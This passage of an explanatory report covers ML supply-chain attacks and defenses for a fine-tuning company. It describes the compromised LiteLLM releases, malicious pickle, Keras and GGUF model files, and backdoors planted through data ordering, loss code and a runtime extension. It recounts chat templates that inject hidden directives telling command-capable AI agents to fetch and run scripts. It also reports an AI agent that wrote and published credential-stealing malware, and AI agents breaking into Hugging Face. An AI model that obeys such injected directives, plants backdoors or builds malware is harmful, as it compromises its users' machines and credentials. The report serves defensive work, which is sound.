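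The malicious version 1.107.0 reached PyPI at 11:39 UTC and the Docker registries seven minutes later. A researcher at the security company Upwind reported it at 12:06. LiteLLM's staff learned of it shortly before 13:00, which was just before 6 a.m. in California. PyPI blocked the package at 13:23, and the last Docker images were removed at 14:20.

*Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, by Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), describes credential theft through Python's startup hooks, which are files that Python runs whenever it starts. The malware therefore ran even on machines where no program used LiteLLM. Using pip to repair the installation would have started it again, because pip is a Python program. The malware stole cloud credentials, SSH keys, browser passwords and the provider keys in the gateway's database, and it opened a backdoor that let the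 attacker run more code. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads and saw the attacker trying stolen Amazon credentials within four and a half hours of the release. Park cautions that the count includes mirrors and automated builds.

LiteLLM wrote afterwards that its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malicious version. Someone who ran the checks when installing it that morning would have got the following results.

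The hashes matched, because PyPI computed its published hash from the malicious file. The upload was properly authorized, because it came from the real release pipeline. The signatures on the Docker images were also genuine, because the pipeline signed them with LiteLLM's stored Cosign key, as it would for any release. LiteLLM replaced the key on October 23 and moved to Sigstore's short-lived certificates in November. The move was sensible, but it would not have prevented this attack, since the real pipeline could have obtained a real certificate.

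It is less clear whether the PyPI files carried attestations. If they did, the attestations would have named LiteLLM's own repository, because the workflow ran there. The workflow only downloaded the lookalike repository, so a user who compared the attestation with the expected repository would probably have found nothing wrong. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) says that the signature and origin looked correct because the release came from the real pipeline.

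Only a comparison between the package and LiteLLM's public source code would have exposed the attack. Singh (2026) made that comparison for SafeDep in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*. One added line in a build configuration file copied a folder named "cook" into the finished wheels, and neither the line nor the folder appears in any public commit of the real repository. A reviewer would have found the official source code for 1.107.0 clean but would have seen three unfamiliar files on opening the wheel, so the attack was still grade 1.

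The comparison is hard to automate because legitimate releases can also differ from their tagged source. Singh found that, even apart from the malware, the release did not match its version tag. Most of it came from a commit made almost two hours after the tagged one, and four other files had small edits that also appear in LiteLLM's legitimate releases. An automatic check for exact agreement would have flagged good versions too, and engineers soon learn to ignore such alarms. Reproducible builds would make an exact comparison possible.

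### Waiting before adopting a release

A company that waits a week before installing any new version would have avoided both malicious LiteLLM releases and the axios attack. Cornelißen recommends a delay of a few days for this reason. The installer uv can enforce a delay by ignoring every file uploaded after a given date.

The delay proves only that a file has been public for a week and that nobody has had it removed. This is useful evidence because researchers often find malicious packages by scanning new uploads, as Upwind did, without waiting for victims to report them. The delay works best against thieves, whose malware has to contact them soon after installation, which makes it easier to detect. But the xz utils backdoor was public for about five weeks before a developer happened to notice it, and SolarWinds' customers ran backdoored updates for months. A trigger like the one in typo-crypto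 could keep malicious code inactive for longer than any delay a company would tolerate.

Waiting to install new releases also delays security fixes. Park reports that while LiteLLM was dealing with the October attack, it was privately giving enterprise customers a fix for a vulnerability that it planned to disclose on October 27. A strict one-week rule would have left other users exposed to a publicly known flaw for up to a week after the fix came out. Companies therefore need to allow exceptions for security fixes, but an attacker may try to exploit these exceptions by presenting a malicious release as an urgent fix.

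### Installing and building in isolation

Isolation limits what a malicious package can do after it has passed every earlier check. The engineer installs and first runs the package on a machine that holds no credentials and can reach only the company's package mirror. This proves that the package could not steal anything valuable while it was on that machine, but not that it will be safe in production.

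Network isolation suits a fine-tuning job because training seldom needs the internet once the model and data are in place. The block has to cover DNS queries, which torchtriton used to send files out. A LiteLLM gateway is much harder to isolate because its purpose is to hold keys and contact outside services. Isolation also would not stop a malicious package that alters the fine-tuned model instead of stealing passwords, since that attack doesn't need a network.

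Package makers need isolation even more than their users do, as John Stawinski and Adnan Khan showed in 2023 with PyTorch's own build machines. GitHub can automatically run a project's tests on changes that outsiders propose, and PyTorch's settings required a maintainer's approval only for newcomers. The researchers first submitted a small correction to PyTorch's documentation. Once a maintainer had accepted it, they no longer counted as newcomers. They then proposed a second change containing their own commands, and PyTorch's machines ran them without anyone's approval.

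PyTorch did not wipe some of these machines between jobs, so the researchers could leave a program running on one and wait for jobs with greater privileges. In this way they collected GitHub tokens and Amazon cloud keys that would have let them change PyTorch's code and upload releases to its download site. They reported the problem to Meta, which originally developed PyTorch, and published their account in January 2024.

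A malicious release uploaded with those keys would have come from PyTorch's own index, where users who had learned from the torchtriton attack would have told pip to look. The researchers would not have gained their foothold if the project had erased its machines after every job, and SLSA level 3 requires isolation for the same purpose. Neither measure stops an attacker who can give a build machine instructions without breaking into it, as in the October attack on LiteLLM.

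### Which control would have stopped which attack

Suppose the fine-tuning company had used all the affected packages and applied just one control at a time. Its lockfile dates from before each attack, and its delay is one week. The last column assumes that Stawinski and Khan had been criminals and published a malicious PyTorch release.

| Control | torchtriton, December 2022 | LiteLLM, March 2026 | LiteLLM, October 2026 | PyTorch build machines |
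|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed index | Yes: pip would have ignored the PyPI copy | No: PyPI was the right index | No: PyPI was the right index | No: the file would be on PyTorch's own index |
| Pinned hashes | Yes, but people who want nightly builds rarely keep old pins | Yes, until the next update | Yes, until the next update | Yes, until the next update |
| Signatures | Only if PyTorch had signed its copy and pip had required it | Only if LiteLLM had signed its packages with a key the attackers lacked | No: the pipeline signed the malicious images | Doubtful: the attacker might control the machine that requests the signature |
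| Build records | No: PyPI had none yet | Yes, if LiteLLM had published them and the company had required them | Probably not: the real workflow ran | Doubtful: a record could truthfully name PyTorch's machines |
| One-week delay | Yes: PyTorch found out within six days | Yes: 40 minutes on PyPI | Yes: under two hours on PyPI | Only if somebody noticed within the week |
| Isolation | Yes for theft, if it blocked DNS and covered the first import | During testing, but not on a working gateway | During testing, but not on a working gateway | For theft, but not for changes to the model |

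Pinned hashes and the delay work best and are the cheapest of the six measures. They keep the company on old files while others inspect the new ones, but neither detects attacks itself, so both fail if nobody else catches the attacker in time. Signatures and build records could have stopped the March attack, because the thieves had an upload key but did not control the pipeline. They did little in October because the attacker controlled what the pipeline did. A state service that spends months inside a supplier, as the SolarWinds attackers did, would aim for the same control.

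This combination is a reasonable defense up to OC3. To defend against an OC4 attacker, the company needs someone to compare the package with its source code, which none of the six controls does.

Pinning hashes can also cause the company to keep installing a malicious release. Suppose an engineer had updated its lockfile at noon UTC on October 21. The lockfile would then contain the correct hash of the malicious LiteLLM 1.107.0 file. PyPI removed the file that afternoon, but the company's internal mirror might well have kept a copy. Every server that installed from the mirror would have accepted that copy because its hash matched the lockfile. The check would have detected only whether the file had been corrupted or replaced.

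A hash gives more assurance when someone has examined the file it identifies. After the March attack, LiteLLM published a *Security Update* (2026) with hashes for the releases it had audited, and the firm Veria Labs independently reviewed the last 20 versions. If a user's file matches one of those hashes, people have checked that file for tampering and found none. An automatically updated lockfile shows only which file the package index was serving when it was updated.

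## Opening model and dataset files without running hidden code

The company's lockfile covers only packages, so somebody has to record a hash separately for the model it downloads to fine-tune. Opening the model file is the greater danger, because some formats can hold code that runs as soon as a program loads the file.

### Why a pickle file is a small program

In memory, a trained model consists of large tables of numbers, called tensors, and the Python objects that organize them. Serialization turns these into bytes that can be stored in a file, and loading turns the bytes back. Python's standard serialization format is pickle.

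Pickle can save almost any Python object because the file contains instructions for rebuilding it, which the loader carries out in order. One instruction imports a function by name and another calls it. In an ordinary model file, the function might create an empty tensor, but the format allows any function that Python can import.

The official manual page, Python's *pickle*, gives a harmless example of 35 bytes:

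`cos\nsystem\n(S'echo hello world'\ntR.`

The letter `c` makes the loader import `system`, a function in Python's `os` module that runs operating-system commands. The opening bracket marks where the arguments begin, and `S` adds the text "echo hello world". Then `t` gathers the arguments, `R` calls the function and the full stop ends the program. Loading these bytes prints "hello world", but a different command could install a backdoor.

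The Python manual advises readers to "only unpickle data you trust". For examining a suspicious file, it recommends pickletools, which lists the file's instructions without running them. It also shows how to write a restricted loader that accepts only functions on a short list.

### PyTorch's weights-only loading

PyTorch uses pickle by default. Its *Serialization semantics* explains that a model file is a ZIP archive that normally stores the numbers in separate raw files, with a small pickle file describing how they fit together. Full pickle loading runs whatever instructions the pickle file contains.

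Since version 2.6, PyTorch has used a restricted "weights-only" loader by default. It accepts only the functions needed to rebuild tensors and a few simple types, and it cannot import anything else while loading. It returns a list of named weights, so the code that defines the model's architecture has to come from an installed library or the model's author.

Weights-only loading stops with an error when a file uses a function that is not on its list of allowed functions. According to the error message, the user can switch to full loading or add the function to the list, but only if they trust it. Many harmless older files trigger this error, so an engineer may well get used to switching the protection off.

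In 2025 Ji'an Zhou showed that a file could run commands even with PyTorch's weights-only loading switched on. OSV's *PyTorch* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, rates the flaw critical and lists every version before 2.6.0 as affected. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw and made weights-only loading the default, so most people who had relied on it earlier had chosen it deliberately, as PyTorch advised.

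A second flaw followed in January 2026. According to OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), the restricted loader did not properly check some instructions, so a malicious file could corrupt the program's memory and possibly run code. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* gives 2.10.0 as the first fixed version, so a company with PyTorch 2.7 would have the fix for the first flaw but not for this one. It also lists the PyTorch packages in two Debian releases as still vulnerable.

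Weights-only loading is still much safer than full pickle, because an attacker needs a flaw in the loader, while full pickle can run code by design. PyTorch's documentation says only that weights-only loading "narrows the surface" for attacks, and warns that memory corruption might still be possible.

### Safetensors, ONNX and GGUF

Safetensors, which Hugging Face developed for sharing weights, stores no instructions. The file begins with a table giving each tensor's name, number type, shape and position, and the rest is numbers. The loader also rejects a file if the listed tensors do not fill it exactly (Düzgün, 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*), so an attacker cannot append a program.

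Debian's *SECURITY.md*, a copy of PyTorch's security policy, describes safetensors as the safest and most restricted choice. In the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026), the format's backers say it "prevents arbitrary code execution". That claim is reasonable for the safetensors file itself, but it does not cover Python files in the same repository. The format also does not protect against bad weights, since a model with a backdoor in its weights can be stored as a valid safetensors file.

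ONNX also stores the architecture, as a graph of standard operations. A runtime that supports these operations can run the model without any code from its author. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, consider code execution unlikely with ONNX because the set of operations is so limited. However, external libraries can extend the set, and running a model that depends on such a library means running someone else's code. ONNX is also far less flexible for training, so it would be awkward for fine-tuning.

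GGUF is the usual format for running quantized models on personal computers, with programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio. A GGUF file holds the weights, settings and a chat template, which is a short program in the Jinja template language. Before each reply, the runtime uses the template to arrange the conversation into the exact text that the model reads. Düzgün notes that runtimes written in C++ process templates in a restricted engine that does not use Python. Palo Alto Networks warns that processing them in unrestricted Python is more dangerous, and the Python package llama-cpp-python had a flaw of this kind in 2024.

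| Format | What it can store | What the loader refuses | Code that must come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pickle | Almost any Python object, and calls to any function Python can import | Nothing | Definitions of the functions and classes it uses |
| PyTorch weights-only | Tensors and simple types | Functions and classes not on its list | The architecture |
| Safetensors | Tensors and short text notes | Calls to functions, and extra bytes | The architecture and the code that prepares text |
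| ONNX | Weights and a graph of standard operations | Operations the runtime does not know | The runtime and any custom operations |
| Keras with safe mode | Architecture, weights and training settings | Python code inside layers, and functions from outside trusted modules | Custom layers |
| GGUF | Weights, settings and a chat template | Very little; runtimes ignore extra bytes | The runtime, which contains the architecture |

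### How Keras's safe mode and Skops failed

Digregorio and colleagues surveyed five machine-learning frameworks and five model-sharing hubs. Most only partly addressed the risk of a model file running hidden code, or did not address it at all. The researchers then focused on two formats advertised as both storing a complete model and protecting against malicious code: Keras files with safe mode, and Skops files for the scikit-learn library. By reading the source code of both, they found six previously unknown flaws, three in each, all of which let a file run code of the attacker's choice.

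A Keras file describes the model's layers in JSON, a plain text format that cannot run code by itself. Lambda layers can contain Python code, and Keras's safe mode blocks them. But Keras also turned other names in the JSON into Python functions with hardly any checking. Researchers wrote a file in which one "layer" was `subprocess.run`, a function that starts programs, and Keras ran it while loading the model.

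Keras 3.9 fixed this by accepting functions only from trusted modules, mainly its own. The researchers got around the fix by using a Lambda layer to call trusted Keras functions, first one that switched safe mode off and then one that loaded a model without protection. Their third attack on Keras was simpler because Keras ignored the safe mode setting, without a warning, when a user loaded a file in the older HDF5 format. Google's security team declined to treat this as a flaw and told the researchers not to rely on safe mode for that level of protection, but the Keras developers fixed it in version 3.11.3.

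Skops relied on the user to approve unfamiliar types before loading. In two of its flaws, Skops checked one part of the file but used another, so an attacker could show the user a harmless type, such as an integer, and then reach functions that run any code. The third flaw was in the tool that writes model descriptions, which silently fell back on a pickle-based loader if the file was not a ZIP archive. The Skops developers have fixed all three.

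Google's team summed up the problem as "models are code". The research supports this for Keras and Skops, whose loaders turn text into Python functions, giving a JSON file much the same power as a pickle file. The evidence is weaker for safetensors, which the researchers did not examine and whose loader has no comparable step.

They also asked practitioners how comfortable they would feel running short loading scripts. Sixty-two people completed the survey, and the analysis covers the 53 who had loaded or shared models before. Average comfort with Keras rose from 4.5 out of 10 with safe mode off to 7.8 with it on, and the number worried about code execution fell from 44 to 8. PyTorch's weights-only setting raised comfort less, from 5.9 to 7.0. Thirty-nine people said a hub with security scanning would make them more comfortable.

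Some of this confidence is justified, since safe mode does block the simplest attack. The sample is also small, and the researchers recruited it through social media and personal contacts. Still, a fall from 44 to 8 is far larger than safe mode's protection justifies. The change for PyTorch may have been smaller because the researchers told participants they would have to get the model's code separately.

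### Code in model and dataset repositories

A repository on Hugging Face, the largest hub, can contain Python files alongside the weights. Hugging Face's Transformers library includes the code for most popular architectures. For others, an entry called `auto_map` in the repository's `config.json` points to the author's own Python files. Transformers runs these files if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`, even when the weights are stored as safetensors.

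On November 24, 2026, an AI agent published a model called "llama-3.2-1b-tuned" that used this method to steal credentials. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which summarizes research by JFrog, explains that the code ran before the library read any weights. The agent published its own keys because it had tested the code on its own machine. A second model from the same account had no weights. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

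Other attackers ask the user to run a script. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model and copied its description almost word for word. The repository included a script called `loader.py` that installed password-stealing malware on Windows (HiddenLayer, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository*, 2026). The Hacker News (2026) reported that the repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours. The attackers had probably inflated the download count to make the repository look trustworthy.

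In PyTorch Hub, a single command, `torch.hub.load`, downloads a repository from GitHub and runs its loading code. Digregorio and colleagues found no automatic scanning or integrity check before the downloaded code runs.

Datasets can carry code too. Hugging Face's Datasets library used to run a Python script from the dataset's repository to download and arrange the examples. Version 4.0, from July 2025, dropped support for these scripts, but older versions remain in use, and some dataset authors tell users to install an older version. Datasets in Parquet, CSV or JSON need no script. Loading a pickled dataset can run hidden code, just as loading a pickled model can.

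### How well scanners catch malicious files

Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded files and shows the most severe result as a label. Digregorio and colleagues found that it was the only one of the five hubs to document any scanning. With Hugging Face's permission, they uploaded their six attacks without trying to disguise them, several weeks after the flaws became public.

Hugging Face labelled three of the six files "Unsafe" and two "Safe". The last got no label because one scanner never finished. The two "Safe" files were in the Skops format, which none of the scanners supported, although Hugging Face had introduced it. One scanner identified pickles by file extension, so it recognized a malicious pickle named `.pkl` but not the same file named `.skops`. Harmless Keras models with a Lambda layer that did nothing were also labelled "Unsafe".

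Because of false alarms like these, counts of suspicious files are a poor measure of how many are malicious. By April 2025 the scanning company Protect AI had reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models on Hugging Face. Zhao and colleagues, cited by Digregorio and colleagues, monitored the site for three months and confirmed 91 malicious models and several malicious dataset scripts. These confirmed cases are better evidence of actual attacks, though they include only what the researchers knew how to look for.

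Real attackers have also evaded the scanners with little effort. PointGuard AI's *Malicious ML Models Discovered on Hugging Face* reports that the security company ReversingLabs found two PyTorch models in February 2025 that gave an attacker remote control of the victim's machine. Their author had compressed them with 7z instead of the usual ZIP, and Hugging Face's pickle scanner missed them. In November 2026, the AI agent's second model triggered no warning either.

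A "Safe" label therefore means that the scanners that could read the file found nothing they recognized. Its reliability also depends on the hub's security. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that AI agents broke into Hugging Face earlier that year. An "Unsafe" label is more useful, since a company can usually find another copy of the model in a safer format.

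### The GGUF files of November 2026

On November 26, 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. The models had 2,428 downloads in total, an upper limit on the number of people affected. The attack depended on the chat template and on what the user or an AI agent did after loading the file, so loading alone did no harm.

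Three of the models came from an account called timdedid. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the words "What is" in the user's message triggered them. The template then added a fake system directive telling any agent that could run commands to download and run a script. The user never saw this directive in the chat window.

The other account, Mir2k, uploaded two models with a Windows program appended after the last tensor, where GGUF runtimes do not read. On November 26 the attacker replaced the original, clean templates with ones that instructed the model to start every answer with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language. If the user pasted that line into PowerShell, it found the largest GGUF file in their folders, extracted the program from the end and ran it. The program could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and give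 the attacker remote control.

Mir2k designed both files to evade scanners. One had half a megabyte of filler after the program, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would miss it. The other used compression to remove every recognizable signature. ThreatRoundup reports that neither antivirus software nor pickle scanners raised an alert.

By November 29 Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found that another site, Ollama, still offered a copy of one. Its hash matched that of the malicious file in Düzgün's report. A company that had recorded the hash of a Mir2k model before November 26 would have avoided the malicious template but not the Windows program.

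These attacks were grade 1, since anyone who read the templates could have seen the added instructions. Pillar Security says the same of templates in general. In January 2026 it counted only about 2,600 distinct templates among more than 180,000 quantized models, few enough for a hub to have people read them all. They would have to read the templates in the downloadable files, because Pillar Security warned when it first described the technique in 2025 that a repository can display a clean template online while the download contains a different one.

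Reading each file separately may also miss an attack split across several files. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) hid a condition in the code around a model and in its configuration file, so that the output changed only when the two matched. The weights stayed intact, so checking them would not have revealed the attack. However, the attack also requires somebody to supply a secret key on the machine that runs the model, which an outsider who only uploads files would struggle to arrange.

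### How a malicious file alters the toolchain

The malicious files described so far were designed to steal passwords and take control of the machine. Code that runs during loading could instead change the tools the company uses afterwards. In a typical Python setup, the account that loads a model can also write to the folder where pip installed PyTorch. A malicious pickle could alter `torch.load` there to ignore the weights-only setting, or alter the safetensors library to change certain numbers in every model it saves. The pickle could then return a normal model, giving the engineer no reason to suspect anything.

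Deleting the file would not undo the damage. Pinned hashes would not reveal it, because pip checks each package's hash at download and does not recheck the installed files. If the engineer scanned the next model with a Python program in the same environment, the scanner would run on the altered libraries.

The attacker could change PyTorch's compiled files without touching its readable source. Python keeps a compiled copy of each source file beside it to save time, and normally uses the copy as long as the date and size recorded in it match the source file's. Changing only the compiled copy would make this a grade 2 attack.

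An attacker needs to do little more to reach grade 3. Engineers usually upgrade pip with pip, so a tampered pip could insert the same tampering into each new version it installed, much as Thompson's compiler did. Reinstalling PyTorch with that pip could restore the altered version. The fix is to discard the whole environment and build a new one from a machine that never loaded the file.

### A loading procedure

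A company can avoid most of these attacks with five steps:

1. Download the repository at one fixed commit without loading anything, and record a hash of every file.
2. Choose safetensors for weights and Parquet, CSV or JSON for data. If the repository has an `auto_map` entry or asks for a script, read the code first, or pick a model that the installed library already supports.
3. Read the chat template in the downloaded files, or supply one that somebody has reviewed. For GGUF, also check for bytes after the last tensor. Düzgün's free tool gguf-radar does this without running anything.
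4. If the weights exist only as pickle, convert them to safetensors on a disposable machine with no credentials or network access, using weights-only loading in PyTorch 2.10 or later. Keep the converted file and erase the machine.
5. Run the training job under an account that cannot change the installed packages. Leave `trust_remote_code` off, and set `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1`, which imposes weights-only loading even where a script asks for full loading.

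If the pickle file runs code during the fourth step, that code controls the machine that writes the new file. It can change the weights, although it cannot put a program into a safetensors file. A PyTorch archive normally stores its weights as raw files, so an engineer can usually extract them on another machine, without loading the pickle, and compare them with the converted ones.

Loading weights should not start another program, contact the internet or write to the folder of installed packages. Any of these is a visible sign that the procedure has failed and a reason to stop and discard the machine, as is a model that keeps suggesting commands nobody asked for. A weights-only error usually has a harmless cause, but a colleague who gets around it by switching to full loading removes the main protection. The company should then treat that machine as suspect until it knows what the file contained.

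Altered libraries may show none of these signs. To find them, the engineer can shut the machine down, attach its disk to a clean machine, and compare hashes of the installed files, including Python's compiled copies, with those from a fresh installation of the same versions. Running the comparison on the suspect machine would be much less reliable, because the attacker could also have altered the program that computes the hashes.

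## Testing the data loaders, compilers and runtimes that can alter a model

A finished model can contain a backdoor even if the company's data, training script and model architecture are clean and its installed libraries have the same hashes as a fresh copy. Other tools do most of the calculation for the script, and matching hashes do not show that those tools calculate what they should.

Training repeats the same cycle many thousands of times. The data loader picks a batch, which is a small group of examples. The model makes a prediction for each example, and a loss function combines the errors into a single number, the loss. The runtime then computes the gradient, which shows how changing each weight would affect the loss, and the weights are adjusted slightly to lower it. After training, a deep-learning compiler may turn the model into faster code for the device that will run it. Researchers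 have shown how to plant a backdoor through the loader, the loss function, the runtime and the compiler.

### The order of the examples

The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, assumes that the loader draws examples at random. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov et al., 2021) points out that developers rarely test or enforce this randomness, and shows that an attacker who controls only the choice and order of genuine examples can ruin a model or plant a backdoor in it.

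The order of training batches matters because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. For example, a weight might start at 0, with batch A pulling it towards 1, batch B pulling it towards −1, and each step covering half the remaining distance. If A comes first, the weight moves to 0.5 and then to −0.25. If B comes first, it ends at 0.25. With steps of 1 percent instead of 50, the two results would be only −0.0001 and 0.0001, because the effect of order shrinks with the square of the step size. An attacker therefore has to arrange many batches.

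The attacker's code could be in the sampling software, the operating system, the storage system or the disk itself. In the experiments, the code read the batches during the first epoch (one full pass through the data) and trained a separate small model on them. It then sorted the examples by how badly the small model predicted them. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a normally trained network labelled 90.5 percent of test images correctly. When the attacker rearranged examples between batches, the network's best accuracy was between 26 and 31 percent, reached in the first epoch, before the rearranging began. Changing only the order of intact batches lowered accuracy by about 11 to 12 percentage points on CIFAR-10, but made almost no difference on a set of news articles.

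Any accuracy test would reveal a collapse like that, so the backdoor version is more worrying. The attacker first computes the gradient that images with a trigger and a false label would produce, then searches the real data for correctly labelled images whose combined gradient is similar. Training on these real images changes the weights roughly as training on the altered images would, even though the training data contains no altered images.

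The attack worked only with a conspicuous trigger. A flag-like pattern across the whole image produced the attacker's label 91 percent of the time, with a standard deviation of 13 points, when the attacker could read the model under attack. The best rate was 68 percent when the attacker had only their own model as a guide, and other batch sizes gave 49 and 56 percent. Altering the data directly produced the attacker's label over 99 percent of the time. A trigger of nine white lines never exceeded 34 percent, where chance is 10 percent. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed.

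Inspecting the dataset would miss this attack, since every image and label is genuine. Counting how often each example appears would probably catch the backdoor version, which repeats some examples and leaves out others. To catch pure reordering, the company also needs to know which order to expect. Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers be able to show where the randomness came from. The company could fix the random seed in advance, calculate the expected order on another machine, and compare it with hashes of the examples that reach the model. It should take those hashes before any random cropping and not rely on the loader's own log, which a tampered loader could falsify. The seed also has to come from someone the attacker can't influence, since an attacker who could try many seeds might find one that produces a useful order.

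A malicious change to the loader's readable code is grade 1. The same change in disk firmware, or in a compiled library with clean source code, is grade 2. The danger to large language models is hard to judge from these experiments because their main language test used a very small news classifier. Large models train on much of their text only once, so the attacker has no first pass to study, but a larger dataset gives the attacker more genuine examples to choose from. Fine-tuning that makes several passes over a small dataset is closer to the experiments.

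### The loss computation

An attacker who can change the loss function doesn't need to search for suitable examples. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, wrote loss code that makes its own poisoned examples during training. For each batch, the code copies the inputs, adds a trigger, and calculates a second loss against the label the attacker wants. It returns a weighted sum of the two:

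total loss = a × ordinary loss + b × backdoor loss

Fixed values of *a* and *b* would work for some models but not for others, and the attacker never sees the data or the finished model. The code therefore recalculates them during training so that the model learns both tasks.

The researchers trained ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, on the 1.28 million photographs of ImageNet. A nine-pixel pattern caused the model to classify images as "hen" 99 percent of the time, while accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed at 65.3 percent. When they fine-tuned an existing model instead, a single pixel was enough, and accuracy fell by 0.2 points. They also fine-tuned a language model to classify film reviews as positive or negative. It rated 98 percent of reviews that mentioned the director Ed Wood as positive, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. The attacker would not have to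 alter a review, because anyone who wrote the name would trigger the backdoor.

Three popular PyTorch projects tested their loss code, but checked only the shape of the result, not its value. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also evaded three kinds of backdoor defense. They evaded two by adding another term to the loss. One of these was Neural Cleanse, which searches for the smallest change to an image that forces a particular label. The third defense limits how far unusual examples can move the weights, and it failed without an extra term because the backdoor loss was already part of every batch. Accuracy fell by at most 0.9 points. Later detectors may do better, but an attacker who knows which detector the company uses can train the model against it.

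This is a grade 1 attack, and a reviewer who read the loss function carefully could find it. A test could also calculate the loss for the same batch with a short, separate program and compare the results. It should compare gradients too, because code can return the correct loss with the wrong gradient. When the researchers trained from scratch, their code did nothing until the loss fell below 2, so a test in the first few minutes would have found nothing. They propose comparing the graph of operations behind the loss with a signed copy at every step. That works if the attacker controls only the loss code, but not if the attacker also controls the program that makes the comparison.

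The extra calculations take time and memory, but an engineer would notice this only if they knew how much the job normally needs. The researchers reduced the overhead by attacking only one batch in ten. Their largest language model had 82 million parameters and chose between two labels. The method doesn't depend on model size, but they did not test whether it could plant more complex behaviour in a model that writes long answers.

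### Why two correct calculations rarely match

A test that compares two calculations of a loss or gradient has to allow for small differences. Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven decimal digits.

Near 100 million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart. If a program adds 3 to 100,000,000 and then adds another 3, each sum rounds back down to 100,000,000. If another program adds the two 3s first and then adds the 6 to 100,000,000, the result rounds up to 100,000,008. The exact answer is 100,000,006, so both results are slightly wrong, even though neither program has a bug.

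Compilers often reorder and merge operations to make models faster, for example by replacing (0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1 with 0.1x + 0.2. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on three image models, using PyTorch's compiler, TVM and ONNX Runtime on a CPU and a GPU. The compiled model's outputs differed from the original's in all 18 combinations of model, compiler and processor. The largest difference was below one millionth, and the predicted labels agreed on all 100 test images.

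A sensible test therefore sets its tolerance well above normal rounding error and flags only differences that exceed it. This is enough to catch a second loss term, which changes the result by far more than a millionth, but it would miss an attack that works through the rounding differences themselves.

### AiSPY: a runtime extension that amplifies one example

Runtimes accept extensions from other companies because no single developer can support every kind of chip. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built a malicious extension, AiSPY, for ONNX Runtime, which can train models as well as run them. As with other malicious packages, a victim might install it unknowingly, expecting faster training. ONNX Runtime lets such an extension read and change the gradients and weights just before each update. PyTorch exposes less to its backends, but other code in the same process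 can still reach the gradients through documented functions.

The attack needs an accomplice who gets at least one poisoned image into the training data. The image has a trigger, a false label and a faint noise pattern generated from a secret number that the extension also holds. The extension checks every incoming image for this pattern. When it finds a match, it removes the noise, inserts the image into the next 200 batches and multiplies its effect on the gradient by five. The extension never has to store the trigger, so an investigator who reverse-engineered it would not learn what sets off the backdoor.

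With one poisoned image and no extension, the backdoor worked at most 3.2 percent of the time. With the extension, the success rate on CIFAR-10 was 97.2 percent for a visible white patch and 97.7 percent for a subtle warping of the image. The paper's introduction reports "over 97%" for all three datasets, but its detailed results are about 95 to 96 percent on CIFAR-100 and 92 to 93 percent on ImageNet. The paper also gives the image's effective share of the data as 20 percent, but one image in CIFAR-10's 50,000, counted a thousand times, comes to 2 percent. The exact settings behind the result are therefore unclear, but the gap between 3 percent and over 90 percent is too large for this to matter much.

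Filters that look for clusters of poisoned examples found most of them when they made up at least 2.5 percent of the data, but missed a single poisoned example. Three tests of the finished model missed the warped version of the attack, which other researchers had designed to evade them. Rahaman and colleagues do not claim that the visible patch would also evade these tests. Five malware scanners detected nothing because nobody had written rules for this kind of attack. The exported model had the same 49 operations as a clean one. A detector based on timing and activity in each layer did no better than chance.

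The researchers suggest rerunning a sample of training steps on an independent runtime. The sample can be small. If the extension alters at least 200 steps and the company reruns a random 1 percent of all steps, the chance of including an altered one is at least 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. An inserted image with five times the normal effect should stand out from rounding differences. The company should keep a temporary copy of the weights and the original batch before every step, and decide only after the step whether to rerun it. Otherwise an extension could be written to behave normally on the steps likely to be checked.

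AiSPY is grade 1 if its real source code is available, and grade 2 if the attacker publishes clean source code with a malicious binary. It is not grade 3 because it doesn't tamper with later versions of the runtime.

The single-image attack used only image models, but Rahaman and colleagues also tested whether the extension could leak a company's training settings through language models of up to 7 billion parameters. In one version, the extension hid 14 bits in the weights, which the researchers recovered without error in all 57 runs. The models predicted text almost exactly as well as before. In another version, the extension added secret question-and-answer pairs at the end of training. For example, a model asked what word came after the morning light in a notebook entry would answer "willow", which stood for a particular learning rate.

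The second version is in effect a backdoor in a language model, and a detector designed for such models rated every example it examined as harmless. This version is weaker evidence for the single-example attack because the added pairs made up 5 to 15 percent of the training text. The work does not show whether one poisoned document could give a large language model a more harmful behavior, such as writing insecure code.

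### ImpNet: a compiler that adds a hidden rule

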